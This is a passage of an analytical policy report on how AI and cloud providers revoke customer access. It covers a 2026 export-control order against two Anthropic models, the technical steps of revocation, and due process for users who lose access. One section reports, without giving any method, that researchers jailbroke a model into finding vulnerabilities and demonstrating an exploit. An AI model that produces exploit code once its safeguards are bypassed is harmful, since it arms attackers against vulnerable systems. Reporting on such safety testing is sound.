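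The strongest part of the Commerce Department's proposal was a power to impose special measures. If the department found that a foreign person was using US infrastructure for malicious cyber activity, or that a country was a significant source of it, it could prohibit or restrict accounts held by that person or by people in that country. This would include existing accounts, so a provider would have to close or limit them based on the department's finding, whatever its own records showed. Section 311 of the PATRIOT Act already gives the US government a similar power over foreign banks' accounts with American banks.

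Commerce does not appear to have finalised any of these proposed rules. The proposed requirement that providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential for cyberattacks came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The 2021 order remained, so the department could still revive the identification programme and the special measures. Cloud companies that verify their foreign customers today do so because of other laws or by choice.

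The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Unlike the November rule, the act would give BIS clear authority from Congress to regulate remote access to controlled items in the same way as exports, including through licences and penalties. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November. If it does not do so before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse.

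IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* reports that Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced four more bills in August. One would extend the period for bringing export-control cases from five years to ten, so a provider would need to keep its records twice as long to show that it had screened a customer properly. Another would have BIS examine whether US-based affiliates of listed companies can obtain products that their foreign parents cannot. The Affiliates Rule leaves this gap because it does not apply to US companies. This second bill would require a review but would not itself oblige a provider to cut off a customer.

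### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

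Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on the Friday. Its central sentence, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in the United States, and applied until further notice. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

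Anthropic received what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which the government uses to inform a company that a particular supply needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the extension of export controls to models and access to them as unprecedented. Anthropic's competitors received no such letter and continued to sell their own models to foreigners.

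That evening Anthropic switched both models off for every customer worldwide. Its older models stayed available, so in practice customers stepped down to Claude Opus 4.8 and others. The change was harder for some business customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find internal tools that called the two models through the API, especially tools that adopted the newest model automatically, and to disable or reroute them.

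### Why Anthropic did not cut off only foreign users

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives as reasons that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Its identity checks covered only some users and did not reliably establish citizenship.

Anthropic would have needed immigration records as well as passports to identify the users covered by the letter, because the definition of "foreign person" in export law excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States and some refugees. An Indian engineer in Seattle with a green card could therefore use Fable 5 under the letter, but an Indian colleague with a temporary work visa could not.

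With so many users, even a small error rate would have been serious. Anthropic said that "hundreds of millions" of people had access to the model. Suppose there were 200 million, 150 million of them foreign, and Anthropic had built a nationality check that was right 99.9% of the time. About 150,000 foreigners would have kept access, each a possible breach of the order, and about 50,000 Americans would have wrongly lost access.

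Business accounts posed a different problem because Anthropic sees a company's requests without knowing who typed them. A company may serve thousands of employees and clients through one API key. An American bank could have had a foreign analyst on every team. Only the bank could have separated those analysts from its other users, and it would have needed time.

Mythos 5 had far fewer users, which made a selective cut-off more feasible, and the government eventually arranged one. On 26 June it allowed access for a named group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the new letter, which lifted the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex and for "their foreign national" employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, but under the new letter it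 only had to check the customer's name. Commerce could have written the original order this way and kept at least some of the approved partners online.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter referred to a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, but it did not explain why these two models in particular needed restrictions. Anthropic learned in conversation that the government believed somebody had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, known as jailbreaking. Anthropic later disclosed that Amazon researchers had prompted the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, into producing code that showed how to exploit one.

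Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the finding narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and previously known. The company argued that every developer's safeguards have similar flaws, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

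Anthropic's later tests supported its account. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with access to the other models and Amazon's report could repeat the test. The tests could not show whether the same bypass would have led to something worse if a more skilled user had tried it. The best argument for acting quickly is that the government had to decide before anyone knew.

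Commerce used export law, the tool it had available, which distinguishes between people by whether they are foreign. Speed does not explain why the order divided users by nationality. If a jailbreak made Fable 5 dangerous, an American criminal could use it as well as a foreign one, and the order left Americans free to do so. If the danger was Chinese or Russian military intelligence, its officers could presumably work through stolen or borrowed American accounts, while the order cut off a Canadian hospital.

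Its use here was also legally doubtful. Export-control experts told Reuters that companies provide models through remote access, which the regulations do not control. Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model, and the letter was aimed at the model itself. BIS had previously taken the position that potential access to something is not a release of it.

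In an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, more than 100 security experts asked the government to lift the controls. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they argued that the jailbreak only enabled secure code review, which defenders need every day, and that Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they also thought it dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without a good reason.

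Those two arguments conflict. If other models are nearly as good, defenders lost little in the 18 days, and foreign attackers would have gained little from keeping access. The letter makes a stronger case against the government's reasoning than for the claim that the suspension did great harm.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. It stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and faster reports of serious jailbreaks. The order did produce a fix, but it applied to users of every nationality, and the government could probably have asked for it without an export control. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models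 are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had resisted.

Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. It is unclear whether this dispute influenced the order, which came without stated reasons.

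### Automatic and discretionary revocation

A rule that requires providers to cut off a customer can be applied quickly and consistently, and a valuable customer cannot negotiate an exception. It also binds competitors. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that Anthropic accepted it might lose business to rivals when it chose to bar majority-Chinese-owned companies in 2025. OpenAI and Google did sell to subsidiaries of the kind Anthropic was turning away. If US sanctions had covered those companies, no American provider could have served them. The June order, however, applied to only one developer, so a foreign user who lost access to Fable 5 could open an account with OpenAI the same evening.

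The main disadvantage is that penalties for serving the wrong person encourage providers to drop the right ones. Suppose that keeping a listed customer would cost a provider P in penalties, and that closing an innocent customer's account would lose it L in revenue. If the probability that a match is correct is p, closing the account is cheaper whenever

p > L ÷ (L + P)

For a $20 monthly subscription, L is $240 a year. At the maximum penalty of $377,700, the provider loses less money by closing the account if the chance that the match is right is above about 0.06%. The Treasury rarely imposes the maximum, but with an expected penalty of $20,000 the threshold is still only 1.2%. In the earlier example, 1.9% of alerts based on names alone were correct. A provider that cared only about money would therefore close all of those accounts, and about 98% of the people it cut off would have been matched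 by mistake.

For a business that pays $1 million a year, the maximum penalty could be twice that amount, so cutting it off makes financial sense only if the chance that it is sanctioned is above one in three. With that much revenue at stake, the provider would pay somebody to check. The same law applies to ordinary subscribers, but they have more reason than large customers to fear being cut off by mistake. AXA seems to have made the same calculation when it refused to pay Prost's claims, although the sanctions do not bind it.

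Legislators can change this calculation by lowering P for careful companies. A safe harbour would protect a provider that screened daily, reviewed matches within a fixed number of days and closed the accounts it confirmed. US sanctions law offers weaker protection. The Treasury gives credit for a good compliance programme and can halve the base penalty for a company that reports itself, but neither guarantees that the company will pay nothing. The January 2024 proposal would have let Commerce exempt cloud providers that ran approved programmes to deter abuse. The November 2026 rule partly protects careful companies, since a chip supplier can defend itself by showing that it collected enough information about the data centre's own customer checks. But the rule's presumption against a supplier that gets no answer encourages it to drop any customer that is slow to reply.

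A provider with discretion may wrongly keep a lucrative customer or drop an unpopular one, and it can change its mind without telling anybody. It also needs staff who understand the cases. Discretion adds nothing useful for facts such as whether a person is on the Treasury's list, once the provider is sure of the person's identity. Questions of ownership and end use do require judgement, because an employee has to weigh incomplete filings and the customer's explanations. An automatic rule would only hide that judgement in a software setting.

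The time a provider gets to comply may matter more than who makes the decision. The Commerce Department allowed 60 days for some transactions when it introduced the Affiliates Rule, and 120 days in 2025 when it withdrew special permissions from foreign-owned chip factories in China. Those periods let companies find out which customers a rule affects. A shorter period makes sense when each extra day of access is dangerous, as the government believed it was with Fable 5. But even a few days would have let Anthropic ask its business customers to confirm which of their staff were foreign persons, or propose the list of approved organisations that the government accepted two weeks later. Commerce could have asked for the new classifier during those days.

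## How access is withdrawn in practice

A business customer usually reaches an AI model by several routes. Its staff log in through a browser, its programs use API keys, its agents may be in the middle of a task, and it may have a second account bought through a cloud company. If a provider closes only the account that matched a record, the other routes may stay open.

### The steps of a revocation

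The provider first decides whose access to end and at what level. Approvals can be narrow. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for the basic tier of Daybreak covers a particular person or service, workspace or project, model and product. An engineer told only to "remove the user" would not know which of these to change, and someone removed from ChatGPT could still use the same model through an API project. The written decision should list every approval that ends. It should also identify the record behind the decision and the employee who checked that the record matched the user, because whoever hears an appeal will need both.

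The next step is to end the user's login sessions. After a user logs in, the browser holds a token that proves they have done so, which saves them from entering a password for every message. Ending someone's membership does not necessarily cancel the token, and OpenAI's audit log lists revoked sessions and revoked memberships as separate events. If the provider does not end the session, the user can keep using the system in an open tab until the token expires.

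Programs log in with an API key, a long password that they send with each request. According to Anthropic's *Admin API*, whether a key still works after a company removes an employee depends on its type. A personal key stops working. A key for a service account, which is an identity for a program, keeps working even if the removed employee created it. An older type, the workspace key, also keeps working because it belongs to a project area and has no owner. As recently as October 2025, all of Anthropic's keys kept working after the people who made them were removed. An employee who copied a workspace key before leaving can still use it at the employer's expense, so an administrator has to deactivate every workspace key the employee could have seen and give the company's programs new ones. Archiving the workspace ends all its keys at once, but this is irreversible, according to Anthropic's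 *Workspaces*, and would also stop colleagues' programs.

Anthropic's administration tool cannot remove a member who has the admin role, so a company that automates removals with it would leave its most powerful accounts open until somebody closed them by hand.

Temporary tokens expire on their own, but not always quickly. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Web Services (AWS) can create tokens that last up to 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. The tokens depend on a permission in the customer's AWS account, so withdrawing that permission should stop them working sooner.

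Providers can easily overlook linked accounts when they withdraw access. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* on the forum Hacker News, alpinisme described how Anthropic suspended about 70 Claude accounts at an agricultural technology company in April 2026. The company had a separate API account with the same administrators. Its keys kept working and Anthropic sent a renewal bill, but the administrators could not see the usage or the charges because the ban covered their email addresses. Even if the ban was justified, it left the company's programs connected to the models, and if it was a mistake, the company was being billed for a service it could no longer supervise.

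Work may continue after the user who started it loses access. Batches, which are large sets of requests that run in the background, belong to an Anthropic workspace rather than to the person who submitted them, so they may finish after that person's access ends. Agents can run for longer. Anthropic sets no limit on how long an agent on its own platform may work without a human message, while on AWS the agent must reauthenticate after six hours. Unless the provider finds and stops running sessions, a barred customer's agent may still be writing code the next day.

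Stored files and fine-tuned models, which a customer has adapted with its own examples, usually stay with the organisation's account. If the provider leaves them in place, anyone with a working key can use them. An employer wants them to stay available when one employee leaves, but the provider must prevent their use when the customer is under sanctions. The provider should block the material before deleting anything, since the sanctions match may be false. Some business customers can also lock their own data. For example, OpenAI lets them encrypt it under a key they control, and revoking the key makes earlier data inaccessible.

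When a provider withdraws access, it also has to stop billing. Otherwise, customers keep paying for a service they can't use, and the provider has to freeze any payment from a sanctioned customer. Refunds depend on why access was revoked. Sanctions rule them out, and OpenAI's biology terms let it end access without giving a refund. A customer who has only moved to an unsupported country has done nothing to forfeit unused credit and should get it back.

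### Choosing a response

A provider can ask the customer for information, move the customer to a lower level of access, suspend the account during a review, or terminate the account. AWS begins by asking for information from customers of Amazon Bedrock, its service for using many companies' models. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS sends these requests to the email address on the account and may suspend a customer who breaks the rules or does not answer. A company could therefore lose the service because the employee who read that inbox has left.

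OpenAI follows a longer series of steps when a developer's users seem to be seeking dangerous biological or chemical information. It may delay answers while it runs more checks, return errors and send a warning email. If the requests continue, usually past seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model. It can also block a single end user, but it currently cannot lift the block. Under its cyber safeguards, a restriction normally lasts seven days, even if it covers a whole organisation. An innocent person blocked individually under the biological and chemical rules may therefore lose access for longer than one whose whole organisation is restricted under the cyber safeguards.

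The right response depends on how certain the record is and how much harm the account could do.

| | Ordinary account | Account with dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful record or match | Ask for information and leave access alone | Step down or suspend during the review |
| Firm record and match | Step down, or end access on an announced date | End the dangerous access at once |

A mandatory revocation rule overrides the table, because a provider that is sure of the match must end even an ordinary account immediately.

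For doubtful cases, let p be the probability that the match is right, h the harm a barred user does in a day of continued access, and c the harm a day's suspension does to an innocent customer. Suspending during the review does less harm than waiting if

p × h > (1 − p) × c

In the earlier example, matching on names alone gave 190 true matches and about 10,000 false ones, so suspension would make sense only if h were more than about 53 times c. That is implausible for a chatbot subscription, so the provider should ask for a date of birth. Once the provider used dates of birth, it had 190 true matches and 100 false ones, and suspension made sense if h was more than about half of c.

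When a postdoc leaves a laboratory that OpenAI has approved for its biology programme, the university's report reliably establishes the departure. If nothing suggests that the postdoc is dangerous, reducing their access is enough. They lose the programme's capabilities but keep any ordinary personal account, while the university replaces shared keys and stops any agents left running. If the laboratory also uses Claude, the postdoc should share any private projects before leaving, because Anthropic does not let colleagues open a removed member's private projects or chats, although the organisation's primary owner can still export them.

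A bounced email alone leaves the postdoc's affiliation in doubt, since the university may have changed its email system. The provider should ask the university whether the postdoc still works there, and reduce the account's access if it gets no answer within a week or so. If the university dismissed the postdoc for misusing the model, suspending the postdoc's personal account would also be reasonable.

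Withdrawing access can be difficult even when a company has just been placed on a sanctions list. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner 49.13% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and the company asked a New Delhi court to order their return because employees could not reach their email or the data they needed for daily work. Microsoft restored the services within days and was discussing continuity of service with the EU, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara had meanwhile turned to Rediff, an Indian email company, but the new service could not retrieve old messages, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

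Microsoft had identified the right company, but it was unclear whether the law required the suspension. Nayara called it a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, though Microsoft had reason to be cautious because its European subsidiaries have to obey EU law. A provider that screens against foreign lists needs to be sure what each list requires of it, and Microsoft might have avoided the court case by asking the EU first. If the US Treasury had listed Nayara without issuing a licence, the requirement would have been clear. Microsoft would have had to disable logins and keys, stop jobs and billing, and freeze any credit immediately.

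### Customers who arrive through another company

When customers buy Anthropic's models through a cloud provider, the company with the best identity records is often not the one that set the access rule or runs the model. Amazon and Google brought in 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). They billed the customers, although Anthropic contracts with those customers directly. With Microsoft included, the share was 48% in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

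| Route to Claude | Who holds identity and billing records | Who can stop requests | Who needs to tell whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody, for an individual user |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Mostly AWS | Anthropic or AWS | Each must tell the other |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Anthropic tells AWS its rules, and AWS applies them |
| Another company's app | The app's owner | The owner for one user, the model's host for the whole app | The owner reports barred users, and the host reports misuse |

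On Bedrock, Anthropic cannot revoke access itself. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS runs the models in accounts that their developers cannot enter, and the developers see neither the logs nor customers' prompts. AWS keeps traffic to Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days to look for abuse but does not share it with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore can't look for clues such as time zones on Bedrock, as it does on its own accounts. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* still mentioned that AWS might share measurements from its automated checks with developers.

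Anthropic learns little about customers when they first get access, either. AWS's *Request access to models* describes a form for first-time users of Anthropic's models that asks for the company's name, website, industry and intended use, but not its owners. AWS grants access as soon as the company submits the form. One form can cover all the accounts in a corporate group, so a subsidiary may never have completed one.

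On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the models, while AWS handles logins and payment. Signing up creates a new Anthropic organisation, separate from any the customer already has, so Anthropic must look for both when it withdraws access. Anthropic also tells customers they can use more than one platform and switch when one fails. If it cut off a customer who had set up automatic switching, the customer's software might continue running on Amazon Bedrock. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to tell AWS about the revocation.

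Selling through traditional resellers can make re-screening harder. The US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC, 2023) found 1,339 apparent sanctions violations by Microsoft between 2012 and 2019, in sales and services worth about $12.1 million. Resellers did not always tell Microsoft who the end customers were, and some Microsoft employees in Russia used a pseudonym to order software for a sanctioned company's subsidiary. Microsoft also sometimes failed to re-screen existing customers promptly after the sanctions list changed. It reported itself, paid about $3 million, closed the accounts and deactivated the licence keys so that the customers could not activate the software. It now screens customers continuously, not only at purchase. A model developer could contractually require its resellers to do the same and to report each end customer's name and status changes promptly.

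All the users of an app built on a model share one account, and only the app's owner knows who they are. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a partial remedy. Vercel, which relays requests to several model developers, lets an app attach a code for each user that does not reveal who the user is. The model's developer can then block one abusive user without blocking the others. But no one can check a code against a sanctions list, so the app's owner still has to do any records check.

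### Rented computing power

A company that rents out chips can cut off a customer's access without knowing what the customer is running on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such companies enforce AI rules by restricting customers who break them. According to the paper, providers could probably tell from billing records and basic hardware data whether a customer is training a model or running one.

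The provider can refuse requests for new machines, cap the number of chips, stop the machines already running or close the account. A cap is equivalent to a step-down, and could keep a customer below a legal threshold such as the 758 H100 chips in the November rule. Withdrawing access selectively is difficult. If a customer runs a hospital's booking system and a forbidden training job in one account, the provider may be able to tell which machines are training but not which job is forbidden, so it may have to stop everything or ask the customer.

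Stopping machines abruptly destroys any training work done since the last checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model that developers save regularly. If a customer using 1,000 chips saves one every four hours, a sudden stop wastes two hours of work on average, or 2,000 chip-hours. An hour's warning would avoid most of that loss. But if the aim is to keep a barred company from training a powerful model, the checkpoint is what the government least wants the company to take away. The provider can stop the machines and block access to the disks, which preserves the work without handing it over while lawyers or officials decide.

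### Colleagues and dependent services

In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a Latin American payments app. The company lost its integrations and conversation histories, which it could not easily replace by switching to Google's Gemini. Anthropic restored access more than 15 hours later and apologised for what seems to have been a false positive, according to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*. Belo's technology chief had complained publicly, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), it was unclear whether the bad publicity hastened the decision. Anthropic cited suspected violations of its usage policy, not a change in anyone's status, but suspending a whole company over one employee's status would do the same damage.

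If one employee of a 70-person company becomes ineligible and the provider suspends the whole company, it also cuts off 69 eligible people. Even if the match is correct, the suspension is wrong for about 99% of the people affected, a slightly higher share than if the provider had acted on names alone. The agricultural company's employee on Hacker News feared that a disgruntled colleague or careless intern could cause everyone to lose access. Identifiers for individual users can help avoid this. Under OpenAI's cyber safeguards, if an organisation sends a code for each user, OpenAI can suspend one person after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access.

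Revocation can also spread to unrelated services. In *WORD OF CAUTION*, a Google customer who admitted breaking the Gemini API's terms wrote that Google froze their entire cloud account, including backups, on 31 March 2026. Revoking an app's access can affect many users, who have no contract with the model's developer and may get no warning. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, an older thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer whose app had thousands of users estimated that fixing a violation might take more than 14 days and worried about losing fine-tuned models. OpenAI's warning period is now usually seven days.

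Once the identifiers exist, separating the individual from the organisation adds little delay, but giving notice adds more. In the earlier example with a slow registry and monthly checks, a week's notice would lengthen the average exposure window from 48 days to 55. If an employer had reported a departure within a day, the window would grow from 4 days to 11. Notice therefore lengthens exposure proportionally less where detection is slow.

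A staged shutdown avoids most of this trade-off. The provider can block prompts, keys and agents immediately, as it would in a full termination, but let the customer read and download old work for 30 days. Customers whose products depend on the model may need a longer period of limited service, but the provider should refuse this if the model could do serious harm in that time.

Withdrawing access in stages is hardest under sanctions, because hosting a listed customer's files and letting it download them may itself be a prohibited service without a licence. The International Criminal Court received such a licence, but a smaller customer cannot count on one. Its best protection is to export its files regularly to storage the provider does not control.

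## Notice, reasons and appeal for people who lose access

Keeping copies of files limits the damage of a revocation, but customers also need a fair procedure for reversing mistaken ones. It should include notice, reasons specific enough to respond to, access to the record behind the decision, a human reviewer, a time limit, and restoration or compensation if the provider was wrong.

### What a fair procedure contains

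The notice should list the accounts and capabilities the customer has lost and explain how to appeal. It should go to an address the customer can still use after the revocation.

Giving reasons matters more than notice or appeal. When Anthropic suspended the payments app Belo in April 2026, it wrote that its systems had detected "a high volume of signals" of Usage Policy violations and that staff had reviewed them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. It did not name a rule. Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, complained that the only way to appeal was a Google form, Mint reports. He could use the form to deny any violation, but he could not tell which documents would settle the matter because he did not know which rule Belo was accused of breaking.

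One test of a reason is whether an innocent customer would know what to send in reply. A customer born in 1988 who is told "We matched you to a sanctions entry for a man born in 1971" can reply with a passport, but one told only "You broke our policies" would not know what to send. Providers should find it easy to give specific reasons for status-based revocations, which rest on a fact such as a listing, a share sale or a resignation. Yet in one of the passport complaints that Meduza collected, a user said Anthropic had closed his account without explanation.

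Seeing the record behind a decision to withdraw access lets the customer check whether it is correct. A provider has no good reason to hide an entry on a public list or a filing in a company register. If the information came from an employer, the provider can tell the customer what the employer reported and when, without naming the person who reported it.

The reviewer should be someone who did not make the first decision and has the power to reverse it. By Anthropic's account, its staff had already checked the signals before it suspended Belo, and it still reversed the suspension after the appeal. A reviewer with the same information and assumptions would probably have confirmed the mistake. An invitation to reapply is a poor substitute for an appeal. The member whom OpenAI told to reapply to its cyber programme had to qualify under the rules then in force, and nobody had to decide whether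 the original removal was right.

Without a time limit for answering appeals, a provider can uphold a decision by not replying. Customers also need to know when a refusal is final. *离谱，Claude 半年封杀 1140 万账号！申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (ASI 启示录, 2026) relays a developer's account of losing a paid Claude plan in October, appealing twice and being told only that he had violated the usage policy and that the decision was final. The article is partisan and the story is unconfirmed, but a refusal like that would leave an innocent customer with nothing further to try.

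Restoring a wrongly closed account means returning the files, keys and settings as well as the login, refunding charges for the lost period, and recording the false match so that the next nightly check does not close the account again. On a $20 monthly plan, the refund for Belo's 15 hours without access would be about 42 cents per user, far less than the value of a lost day's work. A provider that wants to compensate business customers properly could include a fixed payment for each day without access in the contract.

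### When notice before the cut-off is unsafe

A customer can often clear up a false match in minutes, so a provider should normally ask before cutting anyone off. Anthropic's identity checks can give flagged users this chance, but users could make better use of it if the company also told them what it doubted.

Whether a week's notice is worth the extra exposure depends on how many matches are wrong. In the earlier example, matching by name and date of birth gave 190 true matches and 100 false ones. Sanctions law would rule out any notice in that case, but a provider could get the same numbers when enforcing its own rule. Suppose 80 of the 100 wrongly matched customers would clear their names during the week, and each would otherwise lose access for 14 days while appealing.

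Extra days of access for barred customers = 190 × 7 = 1,330

Days of access saved for innocent customers = 80 × 14 = 1,120

Notice then does more good than harm if a day's access by a barred customer causes less than about 84% of the harm that losing a day's access causes an innocent customer. Access to an ordinary chatbot would usually meet that condition, but access to a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not.

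Advance notice is also unsafe if it would warn the target of an investigation or give the customer time to copy dangerous material. The provider can then cut off the risky capability first, explain why at the same time, leave the ordinary account open and promise a review within a day or two. This limits the disruption to an innocent customer without giving a dangerous one more time to act.

American courts have reached similar compromises in security cases, several of which Judge Anna Brown reviewed in *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a ruling on the No Fly List by the federal district court in Oregon. In 2001 a federal appeals court required the State Department to warn organisations before designating them as foreign terrorist groups, unless the department could show that a particular case required secrecy until the designation was made. In 2004 the same court upheld the revocation of two foreign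 pilots' US licences. The pilots had received an initial notice and could reply in writing, but the government withheld the underlying facts because they were classified. The court gave the pilots' interest in flying foreign aircraft outside the United States little weight compared with the danger of an attack.

Notice after the cut-off has to be prompt to be useful. The Treasury froze the assets of an American charity, KindHearts, in February 2006 while it investigated possible links to Hamas, but sent no documents explaining why until May 2007. KindHearts replied with 28 pages of argument and 1,369 pages of evidence, which the Treasury misplaced. A court later found that the government had violated the charity's right to know why its assets were frozen. An AI provider could avoid losing a user's reply by sending an automatic receipt with a case number.

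### Who owes customers a fair procedure

In the United States, the constitutional right to due process restrains governments, not private companies. A provider that closes an account under its own terms owes the customer only what contract, consumer protection and anti-discrimination law require. Terms of service usually leave the company wide discretion.

When the provider acts on a government list because the law compels it, the customer's constitutional complaint is against the government. The thirteen plaintiffs in the No Fly List case had been turned away by airlines, but they sued the Attorney General, the director of the FBI and the head of the centre that compiled the list. Judge Prost sued President Trump, not Amazon. This makes sense because a company that receives only a name cannot explain why that name is on the list. The court in the KindHearts case wrote that notice must come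 from the government because "it alone knows what it believes".

Foreigners abroad are in a weaker position because US courts have generally held that people with no property or presence in the country cannot claim due process under the Constitution. They can still petition the Treasury to remove them from its list, and they can argue in court that the agency broke the statutes it operates under.

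If a company refuses a customer because of a list it is not legally required to follow, as Prost says the insurer AXA did, the government has not compelled the refusal. The customer has no constitutional claim against the company and has to rely on local law. A researcher whose university withdraws its sponsorship may have a better claim, at least if the university is run by an American state, because state institutions must also provide due process.

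A user who loses access because a company mistakes him for a sanctioned person with the same name may have fewer legal remedies than that person. The government never listed him, so he has no listing to challenge, and the company is not bound by the Constitution. The main US sanctions statute also protects companies from liability for what they do in good faith to comply with it.

Air travel has a partial solution to mistaken name matches. Travellers who have trouble at airports can complain to the Department of Homeland Security, whose staff check whether the traveller is the person on the watch list and correct the travel records if not. The department also issues a redress number that the traveller can give when booking later flights. The Treasury could give cleared namesakes a similar number, which any bank or AI provider could check. A person with a common name would then have to prove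 only once that he is not the person listed, instead of proving it to every company.

### The three factors of *Mathews v. Eldridge*

American courts decide how much procedure a government owes someone by using a test from a case about re-screening. George Eldridge began to receive disability benefits in 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire to check whether he still qualified, and consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist. It then wrote to him that it thought he had recovered, gave its reasons, and invited him to send more evidence. Eldridge disputed the finding in writing, but the government stopped his payments. He sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first.

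He lost. Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors for the US Supreme Court:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On the first, Powell accepted that losing benefits could cause real hardship, but he thought it less severe than losing welfare payments, for which the court had required a hearing six years earlier. A disabled worker might have savings or a spouse's income, and would receive back payments if he won. On the second, he reasoned that doctors' reports usually settle whether someone is disabled, so oral testimony would add little to a written exchange. Eldridge's representative could also see the whole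 file. On the third, he expected that nearly everyone would demand a hearing if payments continued until it took place, and that the money for this would come out of funds for other claimants.

Powell's reasoning is weakest on hardship. The government conceded that a terminated claimant had to wait more than a year for a final decision after a hearing. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridge family's home, and that after losing their furniture they all had to sleep in one bed. Back payments arrive too late to prevent that. Most AI customers have much less at stake, but they can't get back the time they lost.

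The test would apply to a biological AI model if, for example, Congress extended the rule for dangerous pathogens so that providers had to remove anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The government might then tell a provider to remove a microbiologist because of an old conviction that a higher court had overturned, a fact missing from the government's records.

Her private interest is moderate. She keeps her salary and can use ordinary models, so she is better off than Eldridge, but her interest grows each week her research stalls. A court would probably give her interest more weight if her job depended on the tool.

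Court decisions do not always reach police databases, so a user may lose access over a case in which a court has cleared her. Giving the court and case number in the notice would cost little and remove most of this risk, because she could reply the same day with the judgment. An oral hearing would add almost nothing, because nobody's honesty is in question. It would add much more if the government had withdrawn her access for suspicious associations, where the decision might depend on whether an official believed her explanation.

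The government's interest in preventing a biological attack is strong enough to justify suspending a user before she can reply. The cost of further safeguards depends on how many people receive them. The FBI identified only 18 barred people in the Federal Select Agent Program in 2024, so if a hearing cost $5,000, giving one to each of them would cost $90,000 a year. About 3.7 million people were receiving disability insurance payments when Justice Powell wrote the opinion in Mathews v. Eldridge, so the same safeguard there could have cost far more. A small trusted-access programme can therefore afford better procedures than a mass-market chatbot, and its members have more to lose.

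A court would probably accept an immediate suspension with same-day notice of the conviction and a written review within days. The procedure would be harder to defend if the notice omitted the case number, since leaving it out would not reduce the government's burden. A private provider that removed the microbiologist under its own rules would not have to pass the test, but it could use the three factors to decide which safeguards are worth paying for.

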